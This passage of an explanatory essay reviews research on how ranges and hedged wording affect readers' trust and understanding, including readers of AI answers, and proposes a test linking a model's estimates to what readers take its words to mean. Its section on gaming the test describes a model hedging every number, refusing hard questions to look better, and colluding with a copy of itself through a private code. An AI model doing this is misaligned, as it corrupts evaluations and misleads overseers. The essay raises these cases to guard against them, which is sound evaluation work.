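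Ratings of uncertainty are also a poor guide to the range that readers have in mind, so a researcher who wants to know that range has to ask for it. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a printed range, the ratings hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), British participants read that "about 555" people a day were dying of COVID-19, and some also saw "(range between 439 and 698)". Both groups rated the number as equally uncertain, although the printed range is more than thirty times as wide as the one Ferson and colleagues' formula predicts for "about 555". Perhaps a printed range reassures people because they take it as a sign that somebody has measured the uncertainty.

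Writers may leave ranges out because they fear losing readers' trust. Kerr and colleagues tested whether ranges lower trust in a study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the estimate that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" gave readers less information than a range but lowered trust more, by 0.26 points for the number and 0.12 for its producers.

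Two recent reviews also give little reason to fear that expressing uncertainty reduces trust. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made information slightly more credible.

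The case for numbers is stronger for probabilities, because words can badly mislead people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

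Using words instead of numbers can also change decisions, even when readers understand the words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, found that people put a lower value on options with a medium or high chance of success when the chance was given in words, even when they translated the words into the intended probability. Testing only what probability or range people understood would miss this effect.

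For the march, the best choice is "2,300 (between 1,900 and 2,700)", with the confidence level if the reporter has one. The word "about" is optional when the range is included.

### Readers of AI answers

These experiments used news stories and leaflets, and people may react differently to a chatbot. Research led by Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that expressing uncertainty in the wording can help them judge this better (UC Irvine, 2025). In *I'm Not Sure, But… (2024)*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people trusted and followed them less, and their own answers were more accurate. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept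 fewer AI answers without improving people's accuracy. Hedges presumably help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

Where the warning appears also affects how readers respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* reports a large experiment in which marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often, while marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches. If an AI report put a range beside every figure, readers could similarly rely on the ranges instead of checking the figures.

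In *Missing Pieces (2024)*, gig drivers who saw an AI tool's estimates as ranges initially trusted it more than those who saw single figures (4.2 versus 3.3 on average), but the difference was no longer significant once they had used the tool. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI (2026)*, people learned how an AI system estimated house prices from explanations of what would have changed its estimate. Compared with no explanation, only explanations with ranges clearly improved people's understanding and trust. These ranges were part of the explanations and did not express the AI's uncertainty, so the result shows only that ordinary users can learn from ranges.

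No one seems to have shown people an AI answer containing "about 2,300" and asked them for the lowest and highest values they think the phrase allows.

### A test built from published parts

*Consistent but Miscalibrated (2026)* points out that researchers have generally tested hedging, stated confidence and refusals separately. Nobody appears to have followed a number from a model's estimate, through the model's wording, to the range a reader understands. The following test is constructed from published methods to do this.

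1. Ask the model a few hundred questions with known numerical answers, and get a 90% range for each. Epstein and colleagues give two ways to do this. The tester can ask for the range directly, or ask for a single number many times and take the middle 90% of the answers.
2. Have the model write a sentence about the quantity for an ordinary reader. In half of the trials, give it its own range, which tests only its choice of words. In the other half, ask the question in a new conversation, which shows what users would normally see.
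3. Show the sentence, without the model's range, to a separate panel of people and models. Ask each for the lowest and highest values the writer means to allow.
4. Compare the model's range with the true value, the typical person's range with the model's, and each model reader's range with the typical person's.

The panel should estimate the figure the writer means, because a reader who knows the true figure may give that one instead. Belem and colleagues found that models' own beliefs affect how they read probability words, so the sentences should leave out identifying details such as the name of the city.

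The comparisons in the last step locate the fault. In these invented results, the true crowd was 2,600.

| Result | Model's range | What it wrote | Typical person's reading | One model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1,900–2,700 | between 1,900 and 2,700 | 1,900–2,700 | 1,900–2,700 |
| Bad estimate | 2,260–2,340 | about 2,300 | 2,260–2,340 | 2,260–2,340 |
| Bad choice of words | 1,900–2,700 | about 2,300 | 2,260–2,340 | 2,260–2,340 |
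| Bad reading | 1,900–2,700 | between 1,900 and 2,700 | 1,900–2,700 | 2,260–2,340 |

In each of the three failures, a reader ends up with the range 2,260 to 2,340 and is wrong. The bad estimate and the bad choice of words produce the same sentence, so nobody could tell them apart from the text alone. But the first model needs better information or wider ranges, while the second only needs to print the range it already has.

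A single miss proves little, so the tester should judge the model's estimates by their coverage over all the questions. A simple score for the choice of words is the share of the model's range that falls within the range a typical person takes the phrase to mean. "About 2,300" scores 10%, because it conveys a span of 80 within the model's span of 800. The tester also needs the reverse measure, the share of the person's range that falls within the model's. Otherwise, a phrase that readers take to mean "anything from zero to a million" would get full marks.

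Models can make the panel cheaper. *KnowledgeGain (2026)* uses simulated readers to estimate how much people learn from science news, after adjusting them to match the spread of real people's answers. The simulated readers score large numbers of drafts, and people do the final check. This approach would also suit this test, but the simulated readers must first be adjusted in the same way. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared programs that predict how confident a hedged sentence sounds to people. A fine-tuned Llama model was off by 18 percentage points on average, while a much simpler program that looked up similar sentences was off by 7.5.

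### How a model could game the test

If a model writes "about" before every number, the word no longer separates its guesses from figures it has looked up. To guard against this, the tester can include questions that ask for an exact count from a document the model has just read, such as a list of 2,312 names, and lower the score if the model hedges. The tester should also check that the model's hedged numbers are further from the truth than its unhedged ones. The test also needs a rule for refusals, because a model that declines every hard question will look better than it is. One option is to score a refusal as a very wide range.

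Very wide ranges get good coverage, so the Winkler score penalizes width as well as misses. If a crowd's true size is 2,600, a 90% range from zero to 10,000 would score worse than one from 2,260 to 2,340, even though only the wide range contains the true value. The tester should calculate the score on a logarithmic scale to keep questions about millions from dominating the score over questions about dozens. Epstein and colleagues in effect did this by using powers of ten.

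The hardest problem to prevent is tuning to one panel. A developer who repeatedly trains a model against the same readers will teach it how those readers interpret phrases, and other readers may interpret them differently. If the panel includes a copy of the model, the two could even develop a private code in which "roughly" means plus or minus 40%. So the model under test should never serve on its own panel, and the final score should come from people and model families that the developer hasn't used in training. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that some small models couldn't reliably turn their own phrases back into numbers, so the developer should first check that each model reader interprets phrases roughly as people do.

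The people tested also need to vary. In the multilingual study, Italian and Hindi speakers interpreted sentences meant to express low confidence as more confident than speakers of several other languages did, so a panel for each language is safer than a single English one. Readers' existing beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) link people's reactions to uncertainty with whether the evidence fits what they already believe, although van der Bles and colleagues found no such difference for attitudes to immigration.

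Attention checks can also unintentionally narrow a panel. The multilingual study excluded anyone who put the lower limit for a high-confidence sentence below 40%, or the upper limit for a low-confidence one above 60%. This rule removes careless people, but also people who sincerely read the hedge in an unusual way. A better check would use a sentence with only one reasonable answer, such as "between 1,900 and 2,700 people marched", and exclude only those who get it wrong.
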